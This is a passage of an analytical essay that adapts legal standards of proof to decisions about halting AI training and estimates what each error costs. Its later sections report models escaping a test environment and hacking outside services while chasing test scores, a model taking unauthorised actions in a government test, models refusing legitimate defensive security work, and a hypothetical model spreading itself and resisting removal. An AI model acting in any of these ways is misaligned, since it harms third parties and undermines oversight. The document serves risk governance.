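Since only differences count, a decision-maker can choose any scale. Tribe describes a method in which a juror gives the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0, then places the others by comparing them with gambles. Suppose the best outcome is convicting a guilty person and the worst is convicting an innocent one. If a juror would be equally happy with a certain correct acquittal and a gamble with a two-thirds chance of the best outcome and a one-third chance of the worst, a correct acquittal has a utility of 2/3. If the same method puts a false acquittal at 1/2, the difference between acquitting and convicting is 2/3 for an innocent person and 1/2 for a guilty one, and the standard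 is 4/7, or about 57%. Members of the laboratory's governing board could answer the same kind of question about halts, though few people find such gambles easy to judge.

The laboratory should measure each error by how much more it loses than the correct decision would have, not by its total loss. Suppose its economists estimate that a correct continuation loses $5 billion through ordinary accidents and a false halt loses $15 billion. They also estimate that a correct halt loses $60 billion, mostly through possible theft of the existing weights, and a missed crossing loses $100 billion. F is then 15 − 5, or $10 billion, and M is 100 − 60, or $40 billion, so p* is 20%, as before.

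Someone who used only the total losses from the two errors would set the threshold at 15/(15 + 100), or 13%, and would therefore halt at a 15% probability of a crossing. At that probability, halting has an expected loss of 0.15 × 60 + 0.85 × 15, or $21.75 billion, and continuing has an expected loss of 0.15 × 100 + 0.85 × 5, or $19.25 billion. Halting would therefore lose $2.5 billion more in expectation. If the model has crossed, the laboratory loses at least $60 billion whatever the panel decides, so that sum can't be a reason for either choice.

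Taroni and colleagues define a loss as the gap between an outcome and the best one available in the same state of the world, so correct decisions have a loss of zero. Günther (2026), in *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding*, instead sets both correct verdicts to zero on the moral ground that they give defendants exactly what they deserve. That argument would not transfer to halts, which don't give anyone what they deserve, but it isn't needed if F and M are defined as differences from the start.

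Kaplan may have understood this better than many who quote him. In a footnote, Tribe reads Kaplan's two "disutilities" as differences between outcomes, which would make Kaplan's formula the same as the one with four outcomes. DeKay points out that Cullison also used differences. If Tribe is right, Kaplan's formula was sound, and the mistake came when people put Blackstone's ten to one into it as if it were a ratio of differences.

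The formula gives a usable standard only if both differences are positive. F could be negative if a pause did more good than harm even without a crossing, for instance by giving engineers time to fix weak security. Halting would then be better at every probability, so no proof of a crossing would be needed. M could be negative if stopping a dangerous model only let a more reckless developer take the lead. Even a certain crossing would then not justify a halt. Kaplan noted the equivalent in criminal law, where a penalty may be so severe that a jury would rather acquit someone it knows to be guilty.

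### A ratio of costs is not a ratio of errors

Blackstone's sentence could also mean that courts should aim for ten false acquittals for every false conviction. *Quantifying Reasonable Doubt* (2020) treats such statements by judges as estimates of relative cost, while Taroni and colleagues say Blackstone's ratio seems to refer to actual error rates over many trials. Many writers have assumed that the two readings are equivalent, so that a 91% standard would yield about ten false acquittals per false conviction.

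DeKay showed that a 91% standard can produce any ratio of errors, including more false convictions than false acquittals. The ratio depends on how well juries tell guilty defendants from innocent ones and on what share of defendants are guilty.

Suppose a charter sets the standard of proof at 20% because a missed crossing costs four times as much as a false halt. An evaluation flags 90% of the models that have crossed and wrongly flags 10% of those that have not. The table compares three groups of 1,000 disputes that differ only in how many involve a crossing.

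| Crossings in 1,000 disputes | Probability of a crossing if flagged | Probability of a crossing if not flagged | False halts | Missed crossings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 93% | 14% | 40 | 60 |
| 200 | 69% | 3% | 80 | 20 |
| 50 | 32% | 0.6% | 95 | 5 |

In every group, the probability of a crossing is above 20% when the evaluation flags a model and below 20% when it doesn't, so the panel halts exactly when there is a flag. This produces fewer false halts than missed crossings where crossings are common, and nineteen times as many where they are rare. There are four false halts per missed crossing, as one might expect from the costs, only when 200 of the disputes involve crossings, and that match with the costs is a coincidence.

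Forcing the errors into a chosen ratio would raise their total cost. To reach four false halts per missed crossing in the group with 600 crossings, the panel would have to halt some of the 420 models that the evaluation had not flagged. Halting 140 of them at random would, on average, prevent 20 missed crossings, saving $800 billion, and add 120 false halts, costing $1,200 billion. There would then be 160 false halts and 40 missed crossings, and the laboratory would be $400 billion worse off. DeKay therefore objects to aiming for a particular error ratio but has no objection to standards of proof stated as probabilities.

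A ratio of errors also doesn't show how many errors there are. Ronald Allen and Larry Laudan give an extreme example, repeated on Jotwell, a website that reviews legal scholarship. A system that convicts 9 innocent people and acquits 90 guilty ones in every 100 trials satisfies Blackstone's ratio but gets 99 of the 100 verdicts wrong.

By contrast, we can rank any two sets of results by the costs of their errors. Cullerne Bown (2018), in *The Criminal Justice System as a Problem in Binary Classification*, imagines one legal policy that leads to 1,300 false acquittals and 385 false convictions, and another that leads to 1,572 and 101 in the same cases. He argues that the law has no rule for saying which is better, and proposes borrowing a measure from research on search engines, but a ratio of costs already supplies a rule. Suppose a false conviction does ten times as much harm as a false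 acquittal, each compared with the correct verdict. Then the first policy's errors do 5,150 units of harm and the second's do 2,582. The second policy would be better even if the two errors were equally harmful, because it leads to 12 fewer of them.

An AI agreement should therefore not set a target ratio of false halts to missed crossings. The parties would struggle to count either kind of error, and they could meet the target while making worse decisions.

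### What the rule assumes

The derivation allows only two choices, but Taroni and colleagues stress that a decision-maker has to list every available action. Forensic examiners, for example, can declare a match, rule one out or call the comparison inconclusive. Suppose the laboratory could also continue training under much tighter security, which would cost $4 billion whether or not the model had crossed and would cut the extra loss from a missed crossing from $40 billion to $10 billion. The expected loss of this option is $4 billion plus p × $10 billion. Ordinary training is then best below a probability of about 13%, tighter security is best between 13% and 30%, and a halt is best above 30%, so two standards replace the single standard of 20%.

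The costs also have to stay fixed as the probability changes. Tribe doubts that they do, because convicting an innocent person on thin evidence seems worse than convicting one who had looked almost certainly guilty. Engineers might likewise resent a false halt more if the panel had ordered it on a weak suspicion. Tribe warns that there might then be no single probability above which conviction is always right. DeKay answers with a short proof that there is still exactly one standard if the costs change linearly, with false convictions becoming less costly and false acquittals more costly as the probability of guilt rises. If the two costs change at the same rate, the standard is the same as before.

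Costs can also vary from one model to another, but the drafters of the charter should still estimate F and M before any particular model is in dispute, rather than let the panel set p* afresh each time. Tribe argues that jurors who hope a defendant is guilty may let that hope affect both their reading of the evidence and their choice of standard. Panel members who badly want the new model to be safe would face the same temptation. Tribe would have lawmakers choose the standard for a whole class of cases, and the Supreme Court said in *Santosky* that it must be set in advance.

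Both costs must be finite. If M were infinite, p* would be zero and the panel would have to halt at any probability of a crossing, however small. Since nobody can rule out a crossing, this would ban training in practice. Conversely, a juror who attached an infinite cost to false convictions could never convict anyone. *Error Aversions and Due Process* discusses a Texas case in which a lawyer asked prospective jurors whether they agreed with Blackstone's ratio, and the appeals court remarked that some might disagree because they found any error unacceptable.

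The panel must also be able to state a probability, though it often need not be precise. The nine experts gave answers from 30% to 85%. If p* is 20%, every answer is above it, so they can order a halt without settling their disagreement. If p* is 50%, some answers are above it and others below, so they need to do more work.

Finally, the rule assumes that the standard of proof doesn't affect which cases arise. Tribe objects that Kaplan and Cullison's model leaves out facts such as how many innocent people go to trial or how much crime a given standard deters. The model doesn't need the number of innocent defendants, because choosing the lower expected loss in every case also produces the lowest expected total. But deterrence matters, because a standard can change which cases arise. Koppl expects the police to pursue former offenders more often if convicting them becomes easier, and Kaplow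 notes that a stricter standard can even increase the number of false convictions. If the halting standard also changes how developers train or test their models, a p* calculated from F and M alone may not give the lowest total loss.

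## Which legal standard loses least at each cost ratio

Drafters who have estimated the costs of the two errors can calculate p* and write it into a charter as a number. Many would still prefer a phrase that courts already use, because negotiators trust familiar language and lawyers can look up how judges have applied it. But courts developed these phrases for trials, and Kaplow (2013) points out in *Likelihood Ratio Tests and Legal Decision Rules* that conventional burden-of-proof rules ignore the consequences for social welfare, which determine the best threshold. A legal phrase therefore suits a halt only if the probability it implies happens to be close to p*.

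### Standards that require proof of a crossing

If the side seeking a halt has the burden of proof, training stops at a 50% probability of a crossing under preponderance of the evidence, 75% under clear and convincing evidence, and 90% under proof beyond a reasonable doubt. These thresholds are optimal when a false halt costs the same as a missed crossing, three times as much, and nine times as much, respectively. None is optimal when a missed crossing costs more.

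The standards for police action are only slightly lower. The lowest average in the surveys of judges is for reasonable suspicion in 1981, which McCauliff gives as 29.6% and *Legal Standards By The Numbers* as 30.9%. A threshold of 31% is right if a missed crossing costs about 2.2 times as much as a false halt. If it costs ten times as much, say $100 billion against $10 billion, p* is about 9%. A laboratory that waited for reasonable suspicion would then continue training at a 20% probability of a crossing, where the expected loss is $20 billion from continuing and $8 billion from halting.

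### Reversing the burden

The charter can set lower thresholds by requiring proof that no crossing has occurred. The same three standards then halt training when the probability of a crossing is above 50%, 25% and 10%. *Probabilistic standards of proof, their complements and the errors that are expected* states the general principle that a standard imposed on one party imposes the complementary standard on the other. Proof beyond a reasonable doubt therefore produces the fewest halts when the charter requires proof of a crossing, and the most when it requires proof of no crossing.

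Criminal law has a precedent in the insanity defence. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Leland v. Oregon* (1952) upheld an Oregon rule that required defendants to prove insanity beyond a reasonable doubt. If that standard is given a working value of 90%, a jury that thought a defendant was 80% likely to have been insane had to treat that person as sane. No other state demanded so much, though some twenty required proof by a preponderance of the evidence or something similar. Since 1984, defendants in federal courts have had to prove insanity by clear and convincing evidence, the middle standard (United States Code, *Insanity defense*, 2021).

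The precedent is narrow. Oregon still had to prove every element of the crime beyond a reasonable doubt, and it reversed the burden on sanity because most people are sane. A laboratory would reverse the burden because of the harm from a missed crossing, and might do so even if it thought crossings were rare.

### How to compare two standards

Using both burdens gives five thresholds: 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90%. Since p* will usually fall between two of them, the drafters need a way to choose.

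Suppose the choice is between standards of 25% and 50%. Training continues under both when the probability of a crossing is below 25%, and halts under both when it is above 50%. The choice matters only for disputes in between, where training halts under the lower standard and continues under the higher one. If the probability in those disputes averages 40%, the expected loss per dispute averages 0.6F from halting and 0.4M from continuing. The lower standard is better whenever the average probability in those disputes is above p*.

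This method comes from Vars's *Toward a General Theory of Standards of Proof* (2010), which applied it to disputes over wills. In these cases, a relative claims that the dead person lacked the mental capacity to make a will. If the court agrees, the estate usually goes to the heirs the law names by default. Most American states required the relative to prove incapacity by a preponderance of the evidence, while six required clear and convincing evidence. Vars asked which standard led courts to follow the dead person's wishes more often.

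Vars first assumed that the probability of incapacity is spread evenly across cases from 0% to 100%. The two standards disagree only between 50% and 75%, where the probability averages 62.5%. The higher standard upholds every will in that range, and 37.5% of them are valid and presumably reflect what the person wanted. The lower standard strikes them all down and leaves the estates to the default heirs. Four studies of wills found that default inheritance matches people's wishes 20% to 31% of the time. The higher standard is therefore better, even if a will made without capacity never reflects the person's wishes.

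The higher standard does better even though it gets 31% of all cases wrong, compared with 25%, because its mistakes cause smaller losses on average. Striking down a valid will replaces certain success with a 31% chance of it, a loss of 69 percentage points, whereas upholding an invalid will gives up only the 31% chance. With these losses, p* is 69%, which is closer to 75% than to 50%.

### The ratios at which the choice changes

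The same calculation works for halts. If disputes are spread evenly, the average probability between two standards is their midpoint. The midpoint between 50% and 75% is 62.5%, and p* equals 62.5% when a false halt costs 1.67 times (0.625/0.375) as much as a missed crossing. Above that ratio, the 75% standard loses less than the 50% standard. The midpoint between 75% and 90% is 82.5%, so the 90% standard loses less than the 75% standard above a ratio of 4.71. The only option stricter than 90% is never to halt. The midpoint between 90% and 100% is 95%, so never halting loses least above a ratio of 19. The same three ratios apply when a missed crossing is the costlier error.

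| Relative cost of the errors | Rule with the lowest expected loss | Halts training at |
|---|---|---|
| A false halt costs over 19 times as much | No halt in any dispute | never |
| A false halt costs 4.71 to 19 times as much | Proof of crossing beyond a reasonable doubt | 90% |
| A false halt costs 1.67 to 4.71 times as much | Clear and convincing proof of crossing | 75% |
| Neither costs more than 1.67 times as much | Preponderance, with either burden | 50% |
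| A missed crossing costs 1.67 to 4.71 times as much | Clear and convincing proof of no crossing | 25% |
| A missed crossing costs 4.71 to 19 times as much | Proof of no crossing beyond a reasonable doubt | 10% |
| A missed crossing costs over 19 times as much | A halt in every dispute | always |

In the hypothetical laboratory, a missed crossing costs $40 billion and a false halt $10 billion. The ratio is four, so the charter should require clear and convincing proof of no crossing to continue training. If the costs were swapped, it should require clear and convincing proof of a crossing to halt training.

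The last row applies only to disputed cases, so it is less drastic than it may sound. Training would continue if everyone agreed that a model was nowhere near the threshold, but a serious dispute would be enough to stop it.

### What the wrong standard costs

The average loss from each rule shows how much is at stake in this choice. Let t be the probability at which the rule halts training. Below t, training continues, and the expected loss at each probability p is pM. Adding this up from 0 to t gives Mt²/2. Above t, training halts, and adding up (1 − p)F from t to 1 gives F(1 − t)²/2. If disputes are spread evenly, the average loss per dispute is therefore

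Mt²/2 + F(1 − t)²/2.

The table applies this formula to two extreme cases. The losses are in multiples of the cheaper error.

| Rule halts at | Missed crossing costs ten times as much (M = 10, F = 1) | False halt costs ten times as much (M = 1, F = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 5.00 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 4.06 | 0.46 |
| 75% | 2.84 | 0.59 |
| 50% | 1.38 | 1.38 |
| 25% | 0.59 | 2.84 |
| 10% | 0.46 | 4.06 |
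| Always | 0.50 | 5.00 |

When a missed crossing costs ten times as much as a false halt, requiring proof of a crossing beyond a reasonable doubt loses about nine times as much as requiring proof of no crossing to the same standard. The two rules differ only in which side bears the burden of proof. Even halting in every dispute has a loss of 0.50, which is less than the loss under the 25% standard.

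A 50% standard loses 1.38 in both columns, about three times the lowest figure but much less than the highest, so it is a reasonable compromise for drafters who do not know which error is worse. Vars recommends preponderance as the default when the costs are nearly equal or unknown, but rejects the legal scholar Alex Stein's view that any departure from it needs "unequivocal justification". Drafters who are sure that a missed crossing is worse, and unsure only by how much, have less reason to use this default. If they believe that a missed crossing costs at least three times as much as a false halt, 25% is at least as good as 50% however the disputes are distributed.

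The extra loss from using t instead of p* is (F + M)(t − p*)²/2, so a standard twice as far from p* adds four times as much loss. For the laboratory, whose p* is 20%, a 25% standard adds about $60 million to the average loss per dispute, a 50% standard adds $2.25 billion, and a 75% standard adds about $7.6 billion. Drafters should therefore settle the burden of proof before they argue about a few percentage points.

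### If disputes are not spread evenly

Vars tests ten assumptions behind the comparison. Five concern how well wills and the default rules carry out people's wishes, so they correspond to estimates of F and M. These can change which standard is better. If the person left an earlier will, for example, a court may revive it instead of using the default heirs. The two errors then cost about the same, and Vars finds that preponderance becomes the better standard. The other five assumptions apply to halts almost unchanged.

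The first assumption is that cases are spread evenly. Vars thinks this is almost certainly false for wills, since far fewer than half of the people who make them lack capacity. Vars also tries a distribution in which cases become steadily rarer as the probability of incapacity rises. The average probability among cases between 50% and 75% then falls only from 62.5% to 61.1%. For halts, the same distribution lowers the three ratios at which the choice of standard changes when a false halt is costlier. They fall from 1.67, 4.71 and 19 to 1.57, 4.38 and 14. The ratios for a costlier missed crossing rise slightly, to 1.73, 4.79 and 19.4.

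More lopsided distributions can have larger effects, but only within limits. Disputes with probabilities between 50% and 75% must have an average probability in that range, so the choice between those two standards must change between equal costs and a false halt that costs three times as much as a missed crossing. For the 75% and 90% standards, the change must come at a ratio between three and nine. The same limits apply when a missed crossing is the costlier error.

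The ratio of 19 is much less secure, because the switch to halting in every dispute can come at any ratio above nine. Suppose most disputes concern models that probably have not crossed, and the average probability of a crossing among disputes below 10% is only 2%. Halting in every dispute then loses less than the 10% standard only if a missed crossing costs more than 49 times as much as a false halt. A laboratory that expects many weak alarms should therefore be slow to adopt a rule of always halting.

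None of this changes p*, which depends only on the costs. The distribution matters because the drafters are choosing between two standards, neither of which equals p*. *Legal Probabilism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives a related result that a 50% threshold minimises the expected number of errors under any distribution. That would settle the choice if both errors cost the same.

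### If the panel misjudges the probability

The comparison also assumes that decision-makers estimate probabilities correctly. Vars relaxes this assumption by supposing that courts do no better than chance when a case is within ten percentage points of the standard. Vars reports that this increases the advantage of clear and convincing evidence in will disputes from 6.5 to 9.6 percentage points, but does not show the calculation.

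For halts, such errors do not favour any of the five standards. If the panel is equally likely to rule either way within ten points of the standard, and disputes are spread evenly, the average loss rises by 0.005(F + M) under every standard. For the laboratory, that is $250 million per dispute.

The blanket rules avoid this extra loss because nobody has to estimate a probability. With a panel this unreliable, halting in every dispute loses less than the 10% standard once a missed crossing costs nine times as much as a false halt, rather than 19 times. The 10% and 90% standards are therefore most useful to laboratories whose panels can distinguish a 5% probability from a 15% one.

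### If the standard changes which disputes the panel sees

Vars also assumes that the standard does not affect the evidence and that every case goes to judgment. Both assumptions are doubtful for wills. A higher standard gives challengers a reason to collect more evidence, which would move cases towards the upper end of the 50% to 75% range and favour the lower standard. Vars expects the effect to be modest, because the other side also has a reason to collect more.

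Proof of no crossing would give the developer the strongest reason to collect evidence. With a 25% threshold, it might stop testing once the panel's estimate fell to 24%. Estimates in disputes would then cluster just below 25%, which would make the 10% standard look better. But the same developer would probably have kept testing under a 10% standard, so drafters cannot predict the results of one standard from disputes decided under another.

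Only about 1% of wills are formally contested, and the parties settle many of those contests. The estate usually pays to defend the will, so the will's beneficiaries can hold out in negotiations. Vars suggests that a challenger might need a case that is 60% likely to be right to get a settlement, even where a court would require only 50%. That would raise the standard in practice, and could reverse the conclusion that clear and convincing evidence is the better standard.

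A laboratory's charter could have the same problem if evaluators had to spend months, or risk their relations with colleagues, to bring a dispute to the panel. If they brought only cases ten percentage points stronger than the charter required, a 25% standard would work like a 35% one, and a 10% standard would work like a 20% one, the laboratory's p*. The drafters could choose 10% for that reason, though making disputes easy to bring would be simpler.

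### When to state a number

The remaining assumption is that "preponderance of the evidence" means 50% and "clear and convincing evidence" means 75%. Vars notes that 65% of the federal judges in McCauliff's survey chose a figure other than 75% for clear and convincing evidence. Because juries hardly distinguish between the civil standards, Vars concludes that choosing between them is meaningless until courts give clearer instructions, preferably with numbers.

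Writing the standard as a number removes the loss caused by panels reading the same words differently. If panels read "clear and convincing" as 75% on average, with the standard deviation of 10.6 points found in *Legal Standards By The Numbers*, this variation would add about $280 million to the laboratory's average loss per dispute. That is more than four times the cost of using 25% instead of 20%.

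The effect of misreading a standard is also harder to foresee when the burden of proof can fall on either side. A preponderance rule could require proof of a crossing to halt training, or proof of no crossing to continue it. The two rules should give the same result unless the probability of a crossing is exactly 50%. But if panel members took preponderance to mean about 75%, as many jurors do, the first rule would halt training at a probability of about 75% and the second at about 25%. A panel that demanded certainty would never halt training under the first rule and would always halt it under the second.

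A numerical standard is most useful when p* is far below 10%, because no legal phrase fits a threshold that low. Suppose a missed crossing costs $99 billion and a false halt costs $1 billion, so p* is 1%. Of a hundred disputes, ninety have a 0.5% probability of a crossing and ten have a 5% probability. The 10% standard never halts training, and its expected loss is about $94 billion. Halting in every dispute has an expected loss of about $99 billion. A 1% standard halts only the ten riskier runs, and its expected loss is about $54 billion.

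Asteroid monitoring already uses a threshold this low. The International Asteroid Warning Network prepared an official warning about the asteroid 2024 YR4 once three orbit-calculation centres agreed that its chance of hitting Earth in 2032 had passed 1%. The notice put the chance at 1.3%. According to SMPAG's *Summary of the 24th Meeting of the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group* (2025), the group becomes active when the chance is above 1% and the object is more than 50 metres across. It considered the warning and decided it was too early for immediate action. The 1% threshold was workable partly because crossing it led only to closer attention, which is much less disruptive than a halt. The centres could also calculate the probability from telescope observations, whereas an AI panel has to rely much more on judgment.

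The main argument for a vague phrase is that it lets decision-makers adjust the standard to the costs in each case. According to Jellema, Lillquist proposed deciding whether to allow this by asking whether the right standard varies widely between cases and whether decision-makers would stray far from it if left to choose. Criminal law covers everything from manufacturing burglary tools to murder, so Lillquist favoured flexibility there. A charter's threshold for biological weapons covers a much narrower range of cases, and some panel members may have a stake in the model. Both points favour a fixed number, and a charter that covers several dangerous abilities can state one for each.

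Flexible standards can vary widely in practice. Jellema cites a survey that asked judges how likely violence had to be before they would briefly commit someone to a psychiatric hospital, and their answers ranged from 1% to 56%. Vars suggests allowing a modest range, such as 70% to 80%. That range fits cases where a false halt costs 2.3 to 4 times as much as a missed crossing, which may be an acceptable spread. But a range of 1% to 11%, also ten points wide, fits cases where a missed crossing costs 8 to 99 times as much as a false halt, so low standards need a narrower range.

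Numbers have drawbacks too. Vars acknowledges research in which people made better predictions in words than in numbers, though those studies did not test whether jurors could follow instructions. Tribe feared that numbers would make jurors see their work as mechanical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that jurors who are comfortable with numbers need not be intimidated by them. An expert panel is more likely than a jury to have that comfort.

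Charters should also avoid combining two standards of proof in one rule. Some American laws on confining dangerous people require proof beyond a reasonable doubt that the person is "likely" to cause serious harm. Jellema reports that Vars later interpreted such a rule as requiring 90% confidence that the risk is at least 50%. On one risk test, a predicted risk of 65% was enough to meet that requirement. The legal scholar Christopher Slobogin calls this kind of rule a "sleight of hand" because it sounds much stricter than it is. A charter that required proof beyond a reasonable doubt that a model "may" have crossed the threshold would have the same fault.

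Writing down a number also forces drafters to examine the costs behind it. Jellema imagines a law that lets courts detain repeat violent offenders for up to two years, and first assumes that failing to detain a dangerous person is ten times as bad as detaining a harmless one. This gives a standard of about 10%, which Jellema considers far too low. The tenfold ratio comes from an author who was comparing a killing with three days in hospital. With costs that suit a two-year detention and less serious violence, the standard rises to about 50%. Drafters who calculate 10% for a training halt and find it alarming should recheck their costs in the same way. If the costs still seem right, they should keep the 10%, since a halt does not deprive anyone of liberty.

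## What a false halt and a missed crossing cost

The hypothetical laboratory's costs, $10 billion for a false halt and $40 billion for a missed crossing, are made up, and real drafters would have to estimate their own. They could get a rough idea of what a few weeks without training would cost from company accounts and news reports. The cost of a missed crossing is much harder to estimate, because it depends on a disaster that has never happened and on how far a halt would prevent it.

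### OpenAI's two-week pause

In July 2026, several OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that the company had never before paused AI development over safety concerns.

The pause was much narrower than a full halt. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it applied to reinforcement learning (a form of post-training in which a model learns by trial and error) on the company's latest models intended for release. The largest planned run stayed on hold for longer, while smaller training runs, other research and product work continued. Anthropic soon disclosed its own pause, after one of its models took unauthorised actions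 during a British government test. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the pause lasted several weeks and covered only the riskier training tasks.

Neither pause clearly fits one of the four outcomes of a halting decision. OpenAI was responding to the hack and, separately, to early evidence that its Astra model had reached a cybersecurity threshold, and nobody knows what would have happened if training had continued. The pauses are still useful for judging the cost of a false halt, because idle chips and late products cost much the same whether or not a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" but gave no total, so outsiders have to rely on its accounts.

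### The cost of a false halt

OpenAI spent roughly $19 billion on research and development in 2025, according to TheEnergyMag's *OpenAI's Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026). That is about $730 million every two weeks. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that OpenAI's spending on computing is tripling each year. If the whole research budget grew as fast, two weeks of research would cost around $2 billion in 2026.

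The estimate from Anthropic's figures is somewhat lower. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or about $1.5 billion every two weeks, but some of that paid for serving customers, which can continue during a halt. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Anthropic's computing spending was $4.1 billion for training and research and $2.7 billion for serving customers. At the same proportions, two weeks of training and research would cost about $900 million.

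A charter that stops only the model in dispute would idle far fewer resources. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that the final training runs of released models took about 10% of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024. Most of the rest went to experiments and synthetic data. The share was 23% at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers. If OpenAI's share is still about 10%, stopping only final runs for two weeks would idle about $200 million of resources instead of $2 billion, and less if the chips could do other work. F excludes the money already spent on a run, because the weights survive and training can resume.

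Delayed benefits probably cost more than idle chips. In *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*, Forlini (2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson as saying that the pause and further safety work had delayed Astra by "a certain number of weeks". Revenue gives a crude measure of the cost of such a delay. In *An update on AI's most important number*, You and Bye (2026) found that OpenAI's annualized revenue was over $40 billion in August 2026, up from $13 billion a year earlier. If a halt delayed all of that growth by four weeks, annualized revenue would be about 8%, or about $3 billion, lower than it would be without the halt.

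That figure could overstate or understate what society loses. Customers often gain more from a product than they pay for it, which makes revenue an underestimate. But a customer who moves from OpenAI to Anthropic still gets a good model, and Anthropic gains most of the revenue that OpenAI loses. A company setting its own policy would count that lost customer in full, while states drafting an agreement should ignore sales that move between their own companies.

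Any estimate of the harm from a false halt should include the advantage it gives developers outside the agreement, especially careless ones. Customers can switch quickly. When Hugging Face was fighting off the July attack, it tried to use Anthropic's models, but they refused to help, so it turned to an open-source Chinese model. The models' safeguards had wrongly treated defensive work as an attack, which is a small-scale version of a false halt.

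It is less clear how fast a rival developer could catch up during a halt. Denain and Wu suggest that followers can copy what works and skip much of the experimentation. MiniMax's spending fits that pattern but Z.ai's does not, and Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive. If followers do rely heavily on the leaders, a halt would also slow the followers, because they would have less to copy.

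The last component of F is lost trust. People who have experienced one false halt may ignore the next alarm. Suppose the next dispute has a 50% chance of involving a real crossing, and a false halt now makes the parties ten percentage points more likely to ignore the panel then. The false halt adds 0.5 × 0.1, or 5%, of M, the cost of a missed crossing, to F. Those percentages are guesses because there have been too few halts to study, but the calculation shows that F can depend on M.

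F should include only expenses that the halt caused. OpenAI's new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of running the models it covers, but that expense does not belong in F if the company would have installed the monitoring anyway. Any benefits of the halt should also be subtracted. OpenAI used its two weeks to strengthen the security of its research systems, which has some value even if no model had crossed a threshold.

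### The cost of a missed crossing

M is the product of three estimates: the chance that a model that has crossed the threshold will cause a disaster if training continues, the size of that disaster, and the share of the expected loss that a halt would avert.

For deliberate misuse, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) breaks the expected harm down further. It multiplies the number of attacks attempted each year by the chance that an attack succeeds and by the average harm from a success, then subtracts the harm that would occur without AI. Suppose criminals attempt 1,000 attacks each year, 5% succeed, and each success costs $20 million. The expected harm is $1 billion a year. If a model increases the number of attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 10%, the expected harm rises to $3 billion, of which $2 billion is due to the model.

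Cybercrime has better data than most of the dangers that worry drafters, but estimates of its cost still vary widely. Anterola and colleagues use a worldwide annual cost of about $500 billion, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 were only $16.6 billion, because most victims are outside the United States or never report. Suppose a model would add 2% to the cost of cybercrime for a year and a halt would avert half the increase. M is then $5 billion with the worldwide estimate and $0.17 billion with the FBI's figure. If F is $1 billion, the halt probability p* is 17% in the first case and 86% in the second.

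The laboratory's charter covers biological weapons. Anterola and colleagues conclude that the evidence for these weapons is too limited to support any numerical threshold based on expected harm, so an estimate of M for that charter would rest mostly on judgment.

The harm also depends on who can reach the model. Anterola and colleagues scale their estimates up for models anyone can download and down for models with restricted access. A model still in training has few legitimate users, so the harm would have to come from theft, insiders, the model's own actions or a later release. Harm can occur before release. One of the models involved in the July hack was unreleased, and OpenAI took about a week to discover what had happened.

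Drafters could easily overlook the averted share. A halt leaves the dangerous weights in existence and does nothing about similar models elsewhere. If training resumes two weeks later with the same safeguards, the halt has mostly postponed the danger. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports a similar complaint about the summer's pauses from Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee. He wanted companies to use the extra time for serious preventive controls, "which still seem to be missing". OpenAI and Anthropic did add monitoring and tighten their security, so their pauses presumably averted some harm, but nobody has estimated how much.

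### One case worked both ways

Suppose continuing to train a model that has crossed the threshold carries a 1% chance of a $1 trillion loss, and a halt would avert half the expected loss. M is then 0.01 × $1 trillion × 0.5, or $5 billion. If F is $1 billion, p* is 1/(1 + 5), or about 17%.

Now suppose the halt would avert only 2% of the expected loss, perhaps because several other developers are about to train equally capable models. M falls to $0.2 billion, and p* rises to 1/(1 + 0.2), or 83%.

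| Share of the expected loss averted by a halt | M | p* if F is $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $5 billion | 17% |
| 20% | $2 billion | 33% |
| 10% | $1 billion | 50% |
| 2% | $0.2 billion | 83% |

A panel that puts the probability of a crossing at 60% should halt training in the first three rows and continue in the last, even though the disaster is equally likely and equally large in every row. Two governments could therefore agree on how dangerous a model is and still want different standards of proof, because one thinks a halt would achieve little.

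If the drafters are unsure of the averted share, they should average the possible values of M rather than the resulting standards. Suppose shares of 50% and 2% seem equally likely. The average M is $2.6 billion, which gives a p* of 28%. Averaging the two standards, 17% and 83%, would give 50%, which is much too high because a mistake costs far more if the averted share is 50%.

A halt that helps a careless rival take the lead changes both costs. Suppose the halt would add 0.1 percentage points to the chance of the same $1 trillion loss. That is an expected loss of $1 billion, whether or not the laboratory's own model has crossed. F therefore rises from $1 billion to $2 billion, M falls from $5 billion to $4 billion, and p* doubles from 17% to 33%. If the halt added 0.5 percentage points, M would be zero, and halting would be pointless even if the crossing were certain.

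### The case for a very large M

Some of the disasters that people fear would cause losses well above $1 trillion. American regulators value preventing a death at more than $10 million. At $10 million per death, $1 trillion corresponds to 100,000 deaths, and an engineered pandemic could kill many more. If it killed ten million people, the loss would be $100 trillion. With the same 1% chance and half of the loss averted, M is $500 billion. If F is still $1 billion, p* is 0.2%.

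Loss of control could be worse still, because it might be permanent. The laboratory can end a false halt as soon as it discovers the mistake, but if a capable model copied itself onto computers around the world and resisted removal, perhaps nobody could undo the decision that let it become so capable. The July hack is limited evidence for this fear. It showed that models can escape a test environment without their developer noticing, but Redwood Research, an outside group that OpenAI brought in, attributed the behaviour to the pursuit of higher test scores rather than to a longer-term scheme.

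Including human extinction makes M enormous. Eight billion deaths at $10 million each come to $80 quadrillion, without counting future generations. If continuing brought a 0.1% chance of extinction and a halt would avert half of it, M would be $40 trillion. With F at $1 billion, the laboratory should halt when the probability of a crossing reaches about one in 40,000.

### The case for a very large F

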